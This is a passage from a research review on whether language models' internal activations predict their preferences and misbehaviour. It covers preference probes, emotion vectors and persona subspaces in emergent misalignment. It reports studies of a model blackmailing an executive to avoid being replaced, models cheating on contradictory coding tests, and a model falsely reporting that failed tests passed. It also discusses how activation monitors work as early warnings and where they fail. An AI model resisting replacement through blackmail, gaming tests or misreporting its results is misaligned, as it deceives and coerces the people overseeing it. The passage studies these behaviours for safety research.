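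In Qwen, steering gave little control over the model's choices even though the probe predicted them accurately. The probe was more accurate than Gemma's, but steering changed Qwen's choices by at most 6 percentage points at a strength that gave almost complete control over Gemma's, and by at most 17 points at much higher strengths. This pilot used only ten pairs of tasks, and steering may work differently in Qwen because the model uses only part of its network for each token.

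Ablation also makes the result for Gemma harder to interpret. Removing the preference vector changed only 1 to 2% of its choices, whereas removing random directions changed 3 to 25%. The vector can control Gemma's choices but does not seem necessary for them. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the computation is spread over many directions, so the others compensate when one is removed.

### What "good" means in these directions

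A direction that predicts preferences may represent something broader than preference. Gilg and colleagues' probe also distinguished true statements from false ones, with average scores about 1.9 standard deviations apart in Gemma and 1.3 in Qwen. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a single axis that encodes both what a model judges to be good and what it accepts as true. If the probe partly measures agreement, it might give a high score to a true statement about something the model would rather avoid.

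Other directions concern how well a task is going. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, had Qwen3-8B process conversations in which an assistant guesses a hidden rule for editing paragraphs. They derived an axis by comparing activations before and after the point in a paragraph where the assistant satisfied the rule. Steering towards the successful end made Qwen less likely to reconsider its approach to mathematics problems and more likely to say that its answer would be correct. But steering along this axis at one of several options in a prompt did not make Qwen choose that option more often. The axis seems to represent confidence in the current approach, which a model could have while doing work it would not have chosen.

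### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Researchers can also look for what attracts or repels a model without fitting a direction to its choices. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, using 171 emotion words, including "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 1,200 short stories in which a character experiences the emotion. The researchers averaged the activations over each story from its 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear, and then over all the stories for that emotion. They subtracted the average for all emotions from each of these averages. They also removed the main directions in which activations vary on emotionally neutral text, so that the resulting emotion vectors would reflect less of the stories' style and structure.

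The vectors respond to the meaning of a prompt and not only to emotional words. When a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol, the reading for "terrified" in later layers is higher if the dose is 8,000 mg than if it is 1,000 mg. The vectors differ mainly along a dimension from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, which had a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83 in two small open models, without steering them, so this structure is not unique to Claude. Sofroniew and colleagues think a simple text encoder might produce a similar arrangement, so the structure is weak evidence about what drives a model's behaviour.

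The researchers had Claude choose between every pair of 64 activities, in both orders, and turned the results into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. They then asked Claude how it would feel about each activity and measured the activation of emotion vectors at the words describing it. Activation of the "blissful" vector had a correlation of 0.71 with the Elo scores, and activation of the "hostile" vector had a correlation of −0.74. These were among the strongest of 171 correlations, but chance would rarely produce values this large with 64 activities.

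Next, the researchers steered with one of 35 vectors at a time on the words describing half of the activities. "Blissful" raised these activities' scores by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, an activity that had an even chance of being chosen would then win about 77% or 15% of the time, respectively. Vectors that correlated more strongly with preference also had larger steering effects (r = 0.85), so here, unlike in Qwen, the correlation was a good guide to the effect of steering. However, steering may have worked by changing what the activity seemed to involve, since adding "hostile" to the description of a chore could make the chore itself seem unpleasant.

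Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion vectors represent the emotion relevant to the current or next few words and do not continuously track how the Assistant feels, so they do not measure values in the sense of stable dispositions. Readings just before the Assistant's reply correlated at 0.87 with readings during its first 20 tokens, but this test used only eight prompts and predicted only other activations. The researchers use "functional emotions" to mean behaviour modelled on that of a person with the emotion, and do not claim that Claude feels anything.

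### Desperation, calm and misconduct

The study tested whether steering changes how often the model resorts to blackmail. In a fictional scenario, Claude works as an email assistant and learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive responsible is having an affair. According to IT Brief, a technology news site, an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of trials. Steering with "desperate" raised this rate, and steering with "calm" lowered it. The Decoder, another news site, reports that the reading for "desperate" also rises sharply without steering while the model considers its options. Anthropic proposes using such rises as an early warning, but this one is a correlation within a known scenario. To support this use, Anthropic would have to show that such rises predict harmful actions in scenarios that weren't used to develop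 the monitor.

Sofroniew and colleagues also found that "desperate" increases reward hacking. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, tested this on Qwen3.6-27B with coding tasks whose tests contradict each other, so that the model can pass only by cheating. On a task where it normally cheated in 41% of runs, adding a desperation vector raised the rate to 83%. On another task, where it normally cheated in 97% of runs, they subtracted several vectors at equal strength:

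| Vector subtracted | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Task is impossible | 80% |
| Task is hard but progressing | 77% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task is going badly | 39% |

Nostalgia has no obvious connection with cheating, so part of the effect of subtracting desperation may come from removing emotional content of any kind. The most effective vector, "task badness", came from stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, with no examples of cheating. Subtracting it twice as strongly stopped the cheating, but in 13 of 20 runs the model repeatedly reported that a test had passed after seeing that it had failed.

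The task-badness reading also rose before the model cheated. When one cheating run and one honest run were picked at random, the rise was larger in the cheating run about 77% of the time. This figure overstates how well the reading would work as a warning, because the researchers lined up the cheating runs at the moment of cheating, which nobody monitoring a run would know in advance. A simple alarm threshold would also go off in many honest runs, since 73% of them at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated.

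In a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, the reading was high in failing runs whether or not the model went on to cheat, so it could not have served as a warning. Subtracting the vector still reduced cheating in this model from 18.7% to 4.0%.

### What an internal correlate adds to a fitted utility

Fitted utilities cover only the options that researchers have asked about. The preference probe extends them to any task researchers can put in a prompt, and the model has to process each task only once, compared with around 15 choices per task in the earlier report. But a text encoder can also predict utilities for new tasks, so only the probe's predictive advantage over the encoder can be attributed to the model's internals.

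When a prompt changes the model's preferences, the probe's advantage over the old utilities is much larger (0.63 against 0.11). But a developer who can record activations under the new prompt can usually observe the model's choices directly instead of predicting them with the probe. The probe would be more valuable if a model misrepresented its preferences whenever someone tested them, but because it is trained on the model's choices, it would then learn the wrong preferences.

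Further training can break the link between a probe and the model's preferences. After Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B to be a sadist, the original probe's correlation with the model's preferences was −0.10, although a new probe fitted to the fine-tuned model reached 0.71. A probe fitted to the original Llama-3.1-8B did better on versions fine-tuned to play various characters. It predicted the preferences of every version better than the original model's utilities did. The training method may also matter. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) found in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* that some common methods made it easier for a linear probe to tell which of two answers people prefer, while others made it harder. This finding concerns people's preferences and not the model's, but it gives developers another reason to check a preference probe after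 each round of training, which requires collecting a new set of choices from the model.

Emotion vectors might also extend a fitted utility by predicting differences between trials. The standard utility method treats this variation as random, so it could at best reproduce the 22% rate at which Claude blackmails the executive. If a desperation reading could identify the blackmail trials in advance, it would explain some of that variation. The results from Qwen3.6-27B suggest that this is possible for cheating, but a forecast would have to use only activations from before the model cheats, and do better than a monitor that reads what the model has written so far.

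## Whether one persona mechanism explains emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a good test of forecasts based on a model's internals, because researchers can record activations before fine-tuning and then see how the fine-tuned model behaves. Two studies did this in the summer of 2026 and drew opposite conclusions about personas. Nadaf concludes that training on narrow bad data draws on the model's existing representation of a reckless character. Li and colleagues conclude that harmful behaviour spreads to prompts that resemble the training data, and that describing this as acquiring an evil persona is misleading.

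If one persona mechanism is responsible for emergent misalignment, developers could monitor or block it whatever data they train on, but they would need a separate forecast for each dataset if the cause is instead resemblance to the data.

### A persona subspace in the untouched model

Nadaf contrasts two explanations of why training a model on one topic affects its behaviour on others. On the inference account, the model infers from bad answers what kind of person wrote them, much as in the Bayesian account of persona selection, and uses its representation of that author on every topic. On the accumulation account, training changes whichever weights help with the narrow task, and some of these weights happen to affect other behaviour.

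To look for a representation of the author, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct write a response under a neutral system prompt. The model then processed that response twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. The response was identical both times, so the difference in activations reflects only the description of the speaker. Nadaf repeated this with 12 pairs of descriptions in each of four fields, including code and extreme sports. For each field, the four directions that captured most of the difference define a subspace, which contains every combination of those directions.

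The overlap between two such subspaces is

overlap = ‖UᵀV‖² / k

where the columns of U and V are the k perpendicular directions of length one that define each subspace, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Identical subspaces have an overlap of 1 and perpendicular ones an overlap of 0. Two random four-dimensional subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional space would have an expected overlap of 4/5,120, or about 0.0008. The average overlap between fields was 0.513. A similar contrast between writing styles overlapped even more across fields (0.801), but the shared persona subspace had an overlap of only 0.182 with the shared style subspace, so the two are mostly distinct.

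The overlap between fields is less surprising than the comparison with random subspaces suggests, because the prompts contrasted recklessness with caution in every field. The interventions are better evidence. During fine-tuning on harmful data, Nadaf removed the persona subspace on every forward pass by replacing each activation h with h − UUᵀh. In a separate test, Nadaf added the persona representation to the activations of the original model, which had not been trained on the harmful data.

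| Intervention | Misaligned answers without it | With it | With a random equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the subspace from activations during fine-tuning | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Adding the persona representation to the original model | 0.0% | 45.4% | 0.0% |

The 45.4% figure is for the strongest setting at which answers stayed coherent, and weaker settings produced less misalignment. The removal result also held when Nadaf left the model's assistant direction intact, so it does not depend on damaging the assistant character.

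This is a stronger causal result than those for the toxic persona feature, because Nadaf fixed the subspace before training any misaligned model. But removing the subspace also eliminated the narrow behaviour in the training data, which fell from 90% of answers to zero, whereas a model trained on harmless data still learned its task under the same intervention. If a model cannot learn to give reckless advice in one field, it has no reckless behaviour to generalise to others. The intervention may have removed either a misalignment mechanism or the ability to represent a reckless speaker at all.

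The random subspace is also an imperfect control, because it had the same number of dimensions but probably carried much less of the activations' content. When Nadaf removed the persona subspace from a model that was already misaligned, only 36% of the misalignment disappeared, so the subspace seems to matter more for acquiring the behaviour than for expressing it. All these results come from one model, fine-tuned with LoRA.

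The inference account also implies that bad conduct in several fields should be stronger evidence about a character than the same amount in one field. Nadaf tested this by spreading a fixed quantity of bad data over four fields. The log-probability of harmful answers rose by 12.6 more than in a model made by merging the weight changes from four single-field models, but the difference reversed to −9.2 when the measure also took account of harmless answers. A judge found 26.9% of answers misaligned after mixed training and an average of 15.4% after single-field training, but the difference was not statistically reliable. The prediction therefore has only weak support.

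### A forecast from the first training step

Nadaf also forecast the effects of fine-tuning from its first update. For each test prompt, let M be the log-probability of a harmful answer minus that of a harmless answer of similar length. A rise in M means that the harmful answer has become relatively more likely. The first update moves every weight by the same small amount, up or down, to reduce the error on the training data. The forecast is

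R = ∇M · u

where u contains +1 for each weight that goes up and −1 for each that goes down, and ∇M lists how strongly M responds to each weight. Suppose a network had only two weights, with u = (−1, 1) and ∇M = (0.1, 0.4). Then R = −0.1 + 0.4 = 0.3, so the first update would make the harmful answer more likely.

Across groups of related prompts, R correlated with the change in M during training at 0.77 to 0.80, and the correlation was still as strong after 375 steps. R successfully predicted the change in M, but this is not evidence for the persona subspace, which does not appear in the formula. R is the slope of M at the start of training, so we would expect it to predict later changes in M.

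R mostly predicts how easily any training can shift a prompt's answers. Relative to the size of the update, the first step on ordinary harmless chat favoured the harmful answers slightly more than the first step on insecure code did. As expected, insecure code raised R more than the same code did when users said it was for educational purposes, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect common to both. The models trained on the educational version still gave misaligned answers at least as often as those trained on insecure code (4.5 to 8.0%, against 1.8 to 5.2%).

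### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues made their forecast from how far each test prompt lies from the training data. If h is the original model's activation at the end of a test prompt, and c is the centre (average) of its activations on the training prompts, then

distance = 1 − (h · c) / (‖h‖ × ‖c‖)

The fraction is the cosine similarity between h and c. GPT-5.4 rated the harmfulness of each model's answers from 0 to 100. Across the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between the fraction and harmfulness averaged −0.73 after fine-tuning and −0.07 before it, so the pattern came from the training and not from some prompts always drawing worse answers.

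Two features of the method make the correlation look stronger than a forecast for a single prompt would be. First, the researchers sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into groups of at most 20, and correlated the group averages. Averaging leaves the trend intact but cancels much of the variation around it. If the trend is a straight line and the remaining variation is independent between prompts, a correlation of r between individual prompts becomes approximately

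r(group) = r / √(r² + (1 − r²) / n)

for groups of n prompts. A correlation of −0.22 between individual prompts would become −0.71 with groups of 20. That is close to −0.72, the average that Li and colleagues report for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. Yet −0.22 corresponds to only about 5% of the variation between prompts. The true figure may well be higher, but the group averages cannot tell us. They are suitable for forecasting which kinds of prompt will be worst affected, and less so for deciding whether one particular prompt is safe.

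The second feature is that the best layer was chosen for each combination. With about 42 groups, a measure unrelated to harmfulness would typically give correlations within about 0.16 of zero. The most negative of ten independent attempts would average about −0.24. Choosing the best layer could therefore exaggerate the result but could hardly produce a correlation of −0.73 by itself.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, provide a useful comparison because they did not group their questions. They used activations recorded before fine-tuning to predict each question's score after fine-tuning, and accounted for 20 to 50% of the variation on held-out questions, equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.45 to 0.71. But they had to fit their prediction to the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, which a developer would not have before fine-tuning.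 Their scores were also less noisy, because they averaged at least 50 answers to each question, whereas Li and colleagues used one answer per prompt.

The distance pattern might also partly reflect how open-ended the prompts are. A request for advice leaves more room for a harmful answer than a request to translate a sentence. Li and colleagues found that open-ended test prompts lay closer to the medical, financial and sports datasets, in which users ask for advice. Distance might therefore predict harmfulness partly because it measures how much freedom a prompt allows. They found no such link between open-endedness and distance for insecure code, which accounts for four of the 12 combinations. In a separate analysis of four models trained on insecure code, the correlation between distance and harmfulness still averaged −0.75 on a less selective set of 2,000 prompts. Open-endedness may explain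 some of the pattern for the advice datasets, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

The correlation also depends on how distance is measured. For Gemma trained on insecure code, it changed sign when the researchers used straight-line distance, which in that model mostly reflected the length of the activation vectors. Distance also failed to predict the effect of small changes to a prompt. Adding a few random tokens to a question could change its harmfulness score by more than 50 points, but the correlation between distance and score was between −0.12 and −0.06 across three models. For paraphrases, it was between −0.23 and +0.07.

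A new direction, fitted to the harmfulness scores of the fine-tuned model, predicted these changes better, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75. But it requires answers from the fine-tuned model, so a developer can't use it to decide whether to train. The random tokens are also a problem for the persona account, because they contain no information about anyone's character.

### What prompted villains can show

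Li and colleagues tested the persona account more directly by comparing fine-tuned models with models prompted to be evil, either by a system prompt or by eight examples of harmful answers. They reasoned that if fine-tuning simply gave a model an evil persona, both kinds of model should be harmful on similar prompts. The table shows the correlation between harmfulness and distance from the insecure-code data.

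| Source of the behaviour | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Olmo 3.1 32B | Gemma 3 27B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | −0.86 | −0.64 | −0.65 | −0.84 | −0.75 |
| Evil system prompt | −0.08 | −0.28 | −0.66 | +0.69 | −0.08 |
| Eight harmful examples | +0.23 | 0.00 | +0.77 | +0.72 | +0.43 |

The averages support the paper's conclusion, but the average for the evil system prompt combines very different results from different models. With that prompt, Olmo shows the same pattern as the fine-tuned model, while Gemma shows the opposite pattern.

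A persona account is also compatible with fine-tuning that affects some prompts more than others. An evil system prompt applies to whatever the user asks, whereas fine-tuning associates bad conduct with a certain kind of request. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", characters that appear only when something in the prompt resembles the training data. A model with a conditional persona would be most harmful on prompts that resemble those data, as Li and colleagues observed. Their comparison is therefore good evidence against a complete switch to one evil character, but much weaker evidence against personas in general.

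The same reply applies to the effect of format. Li and colleagues rewrote text as code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. For example, false advice about who may donate blood became a function that applied the same false rule, and an assistant's statement that it liked out-of-tune recorder solos became a function that returned that statement. Training on the code versions produced less misalignment in every model and dataset tested, with an average reduction of 52.5%.

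Someone who thought that only the content of the data mattered would not have predicted this result. But format can also affect what an answer implies about its author. A person who tells a worried donor something false seems more culpable than a programmer who writes a false rule into a function, since the programmer might be following a specification. The result would count in favour of the persona account only if a defender of that account had predicted it beforehand.

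### Whether different datasets produce one direction

If one mechanism explains emergent misalignment, models trained on different bad data should change in similar ways. Soligo and colleagues (2025) reported that they do, after computing a misalignment direction for each of several fine-tuned models from its aligned and misaligned answers. The cosine similarities between these directions were mostly above 0.8, according to Li and colleagues. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues could also steer the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with a direction from one fine-tuned version, and that ablating this direction from two other fine-tuned versions reduced their misalignment.

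Li and colleagues found that the similarity depends on which datasets are compared. They calculated the average cosine similarity across layers for these pairs:

| Model | Datasets | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
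| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

The ablations, which used Olmo, gave a similar result. Removing the medical model's own misalignment direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model raised the rate to 15.28%. Removing a misalignment direction identified from one dataset could therefore make a model trained on another dataset more misaligned.

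Drake and Eberstadt found even less similarity between datasets in Qwen2.5-32B. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, which can make unrelated directions look alike, so they rescaled the activation space to keep the most variable directions from dominating. This reduced the similarity between the directions for financial and sports advice from 0.57 to 0.04. The highest similarity between any two of the four datasets was 0.27, for code and medical advice, whereas directions from repeated training on the same code had similarities of 0.75 to 0.84. They conclude that the datasets share part of a persona subspace but each mostly uses its own direction within it.

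Two other findings of convergence come only from models trained on advice. Nadaf compared models trained on medical, financial and sports advice, and found that their activations had shifted in nearly the same direction (a similarity index of 0.90, against 0.11 for random changes to the weights). Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the same three kinds of advice. They ranked attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, by how strongly their output pushed the model towards its misalignment direction. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three versions.

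Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of each version's top five heads with those of the same heads in the original model. Misalignment fell from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical version, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial version and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports version. Replacing random heads from the same layers had little effect on average. Copying the outputs of the three shared heads from one version to another largely reproduced the heads' original effect on which answers the model favoured.

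This is evidence of a common mechanism, and more specific evidence than a shared direction. But the final tests used only nine prompts, and all three versions came from one original model. The three datasets are also close together in Li and colleagues' analysis, so the distance account predicts shared components too. A version trained on insecure code would have been a harder test.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning

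The two main studies also used different training methods. Nadaf used LoRA, while Li and colleagues used full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. Drake and Eberstadt compared the methods on the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B and found that the choice of method can determine the result. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Training data | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
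|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Bad medical advice | 25.1% | 22.1% |
| Good medical advice | 0.3% | 1.0% |

Drake and Eberstadt explain this by how far the training data is from conversation and by the capacity of the training method, meaning how freely it can change the network. Insecure code is far from ordinary conversation. LoRA has limited capacity, so the easiest way for it to fit the code may be to strengthen an existing bad character. Full fine-tuning can instead build a specialised mechanism for insecure code and leave other behaviour alone. Bad medical advice is already close to broadly harmful conversation, so training on it causes misalignment with either method. Increasing LoRA's capacity reduced misalignment from 10.4% to 1.3%, which supports this explanation, but the higher-capacity models also fitted the training data more closely, so capacity may not be the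 only cause.

On this explanation, both main studies could be right about the cases they examined. But it does not hold for every model. Four other models gave harmful answers after Li and colleagues fully fine-tuned them on insecure code. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that the distance between code and misconduct varies from model to model, but their direct measurements of distance only weakly separated the datasets that caused broad misalignment from those that did not. Unless researchers can reliably measure this distance in advance, the explanation could fit either outcome.

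Their training interventions also complicate Nadaf's result. They steered the model away from its misalignment direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. This increased misalignment from 19.2% to 28.4% in the 32-billion-parameter model and from 24.2% to 49.7% in a smaller one, while steering in random directions did not increase it. Training may have compensated by pushing the model harder towards misalignment, and this push may have remained when the steering stopped. Nadaf's intervention removed the subspace, so training could not compensate along it. The increase suggests that training uses the direction, but knowing the direction is not enough to predict the effect of an intervention.

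### How much emergent misalignment varies

Emergent misalignment differs a great deal between models, whereas a mechanism common to all of them should produce broadly similar effects. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Larger models tended to be worse affected (r = 0.67). Models usually learned the narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided most of the misalignment while retaining over 90% of task performance. Zhang and colleagues also found that misalignment usually grew as the error on the training data fell, and that varying the learning schedule did not produce a model that fitted the data equally well with much less misalignment.

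*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* tested eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. For each behaviour, the researchers calculated the change as a share of the largest increase possible:

Δ = (r(after) − r(before)) / (1 − r(before))

where r is the rate of the behaviour. A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, gives Δ = 0.5. The average over behaviours and datasets ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Part of Ministral's score may reflect a loss of ability, since it also did worse on ordinary tests. Qwen3.8-27B may have resisted because its unusual architecture left LoRA fewer places to act. Size had no clear relationship with the result, in contrast to the correlation in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, although none of the eight models was nearly as large as the two affected there.

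In 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on the eight standard questions, the two models' largest difference in any one behaviour had a median of 0.28, compared with 0.07 when the test questions were resampled for a single model. The overall misalignment rate left 40.5% of the variation in behaviour unexplained. Models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of zero on the standard questions, but their tendency to discriminate had risen by 0.18.

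These results are evidence against a single evil character with a fixed pattern of behaviour. A theory with several characters could accommodate them, and Vetter and colleagues did find separate features for sarcasm, manipulation and jailbreak personas. But such a theory has to predict which character a dataset will strengthen, and so far researchers have mostly identified the character after seeing how the model behaves.

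Some apparent effects may come from incidental properties of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, researchers trained a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. About 40 examples of safe advice seemed to remove its misalignment, and further risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, they could make the model misaligned again. They also found no consistent link between changes in behaviour and abrupt turns in the path of the weights during training, which earlier work had proposed as an internal sign of misalignment.

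Zhang and colleagues built two datasets from chemistry questions on a public forum, one with the highest-rated answers and one with the lowest-rated. Training on either caused some broad misalignment, though the lowest-rated answers caused more. It is hard to see what bad character the highest-rated answers would imply, so some of the effect may come from further training weakening the model's earlier safety training, whatever the data contain. A study without a matched set of good answers could mistake that weakening for evidence of a persona.

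### An experiment that could separate the accounts

The two accounts conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they mostly explain different things. Distance helps to predict which prompts will show a change in behaviour, but not what the change will be. Datasets of good and bad medical advice can contain the same questions, in which case each test prompt is equally far from the centre of the training prompts in both. Yet only the bad advice makes the model broadly harmful. The persona account explains why harmful answers in one field lead to harmful answers in another, but not why some prompts are affected more than others.

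Both sides could therefore accept that a model's activations before training contain information about how it will change, and that the change depends on the data, the format and the training method. They could also accept that fine-tuning makes harmful conduct more likely mainly on prompts similar to the training data. They would still disagree about whether a representation of character produces this conduct. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* points out that researchers have tested the competing explanations on different models, datasets and training methods, so the results are not directly comparable.

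A better test would keep distance fixed and vary what the data imply about character. Researchers could write two sets of answers to the same questions, equally false and equally long. In one set the adviser knows the truth and misleads the user, while in the other the adviser believes the falsehood. They would check that both sets, including the answers, lie at similar distances from the test prompts in the original model's activations. They would then fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each set and test both copies on equally open-ended prompts, some near the training data and some far from it.

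If only distance matters, both models should be equally harmful, and both should be less harmful on the far prompts. If character matters, the model trained on deliberate deception should be more harmful, and the difference should persist on the far prompts. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' experiment with false facts resembles the first half of this design. Its result supports the character explanation, because answers written as if the falsehood were true usually caused less misalignment. Comparing near and far prompts would show whether that difference persists on the far ones.

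The researchers could then repeat the training while removing Nadaf's subspace and, as a control, while removing a random subspace that carries as much of the activations' content. If Nadaf's subspace represents the character responsible, removing it should eliminate the difference between the two models. The researchers would need to choose the layer in advance, score prompts individually, and confirm that both models still learned to give the false answers. If the false answers also disappeared, as the narrow behaviour did in Nadaf's experiment, the intervention would not distinguish between the accounts.

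## Whether knowing the mechanism improves forecasts of new behaviour

Even if activations contain information about how a model will change, a developer who already has good behavioural forecasts needs to know how much they improve with access to the model's internals. This improvement, incremental prediction, is the difference between the scores of the best forecasts with and without internal evidence, on the same held-out cases:

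incremental prediction = score(behaviour + internals) − score(behaviour)

Suppose that researchers want to predict whether a model will cheat on each of 1,000 new tasks. A forecast based on how often other models cheat on these tasks is right 850 times, and a probe is right 800 times. Both are right on 780 tasks and both are wrong on 130. On the 90 where they disagree, the behavioural forecast is right 70 times and the probe 20 times, so ignoring the probe is better than always following it. But suppose the probe is very confident in 15 of these disagreements and right in 10 of them. Following it only in those 15 would gain ten tasks and lose five, which raises accuracy from 85% to 85.5%.

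A less accurate probe could be more useful. A probe that was right only 600 times would raise accuracy to 89% if it confidently contradicted the behavioural forecast on 60 tasks and was right on 50 of them.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, prove a limit on the gain. Let Y be the model's yes-or-no output on a new input X, D the record of its past behaviour, V its own explanation of that behaviour, and W an internal measurement. Then

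0 ≤ Acc\*(D, V, W) − Acc\*(D, V) ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where Acc\* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with that evidence. I(Y; W | D, V, X) is the conditional mutual information, or how much W reduces the uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows D, V and X. If it is 0.02 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the gain is at most √0.01, or ten percentage points. The best possible predictor can always ignore W, so it never loses by having it. A real forecaster can lose, because it may misread the extra evidence.

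*Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026), a study of physics problems, came close to the first example. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct questions that included an irrelevant detail, such as the floor area of the laboratory in a question about kinetic energy. Changing the floor area from 10 to 80 square metres left the model's answer correct but made that answer about 2.8 times less probable. The researchers called a problem sensitive if such a change could make the right answer at least 1.65 times less probable, and tried to predict which problems were sensitive.

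The forecasts were scored by AUC, the probability that a forecast ranks a random sensitive problem above a random stable one (0.5 is guessing). A probe of the model's activations reached 0.760, well above the 0.651 of a classifier that used only the words of the problem. But a classifier based on the model's uncertainty about its next token reached 0.727, and with 135 problems its difference from the probe could easily be chance. Adding activations to a combination of nine measures that don't use the model's internals raised the AUC from 0.705 to 0.772 (95% interval for the gain: −0.001 to 0.137). The probe also had the advantage of using the best of 28 layers.

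Mishra and colleagues could control the behaviour more convincingly than they could forecast it. Switching off four attention heads in one layer removed the sensitivity on 20 strongly affected problems, while random disturbances of the same size had almost no effect. They recommend comparing any probe with the strongest low-compute baseline on the same cases, as Gilg and colleagues did with their text encoder.

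### Predicting which rule a model has learned

Internal evidence has more to add when models behave alike on every familiar input. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, created this situation deliberately. They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to label strings of brackets as true or false. Two rules fitted all the training data. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that, at every position j,

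o(j) ≥ c(j)

where o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets up to that point. The string "(())" satisfies both rules and "(()" satisfies neither. The string "())(" has two brackets of each kind, but its third bracket closes something that was never opened, so the counting rule accepts it and the nesting rule rejects it. The training data contained no strings like this.

The models had one, two or three layers and differed in number of attention heads, random starting point, order of training data and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). All reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On 1,000 strings where the rules disagree, 66 models followed the counting rule every time, 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time, and many fell in between. Bellot and colleagues proved for agents in general that behaviour in training does not always determine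 later choices, and these models are an example.

To predict which rule a model would use, the researchers examined its attention heads only on familiar strings. At each token, a head distributes a total weight of 1 over the tokens it draws information from. The models output their answer at the end-of-string token, so the researchers looked at the weights there. They called a head hierarchical if these weights cleanly separated brackets that break the nesting condition from brackets that satisfy it, on at least 80% of the strings containing both.

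Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head applied the nesting rule to most of the new strings. The sign missed some models, since only 68% of those that mostly applied the nesting rule had such a head. The team also tested forecasts on models left out of the fitting, and compared them with a forecast from the training settings alone:

| Evidence | AUC on randomly chosen unseen models | AUC on models with unseen training settings |
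|---|---|---|
| Training settings (layers, heads, weight decay) | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |

The training settings gave a better forecast than the internal signs when models trained in the same way were available for comparison. Without such models, the forecast from training settings was little better than guessing, while the internal signs still worked fairly well. These scores rate each kind of evidence separately and do not measure the gain from combining them. However, in most groups of models with the same number of layers and the same weight decay, those with a hierarchical head tended to follow the nesting rule more often, so the heads do seem to add information beyond the training settings.

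A developer who thought of the distinction could test it by showing the model a badly nested string, as with the simulated patients in Bellot and colleagues' medical example. If nobody thought of it, developers wouldn't know to look for hierarchical heads either, although general attention statistics, which don't involve nesting, did slightly better.

### Signs that are not causes

To test whether the heads cause the nesting behaviour, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues then forced every head to spread its attention evenly. There were two main types of hierarchical head. A violation-detecting head always attends more to the brackets that break the nesting condition. A sign-matching head attends to those brackets only if the last bracket in the string also breaks the condition, and otherwise attends to the rest.

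Violation-detecting and sign-matching heads were both associated with nesting, but ablating them had opposite effects. Models with violation-detecting heads followed the nesting rule less often after ablation, as we would expect if the heads help to apply it. Models with sign-matching heads followed it more often, so those heads worked against the rule. Ablating one head at a time gave the same pattern.

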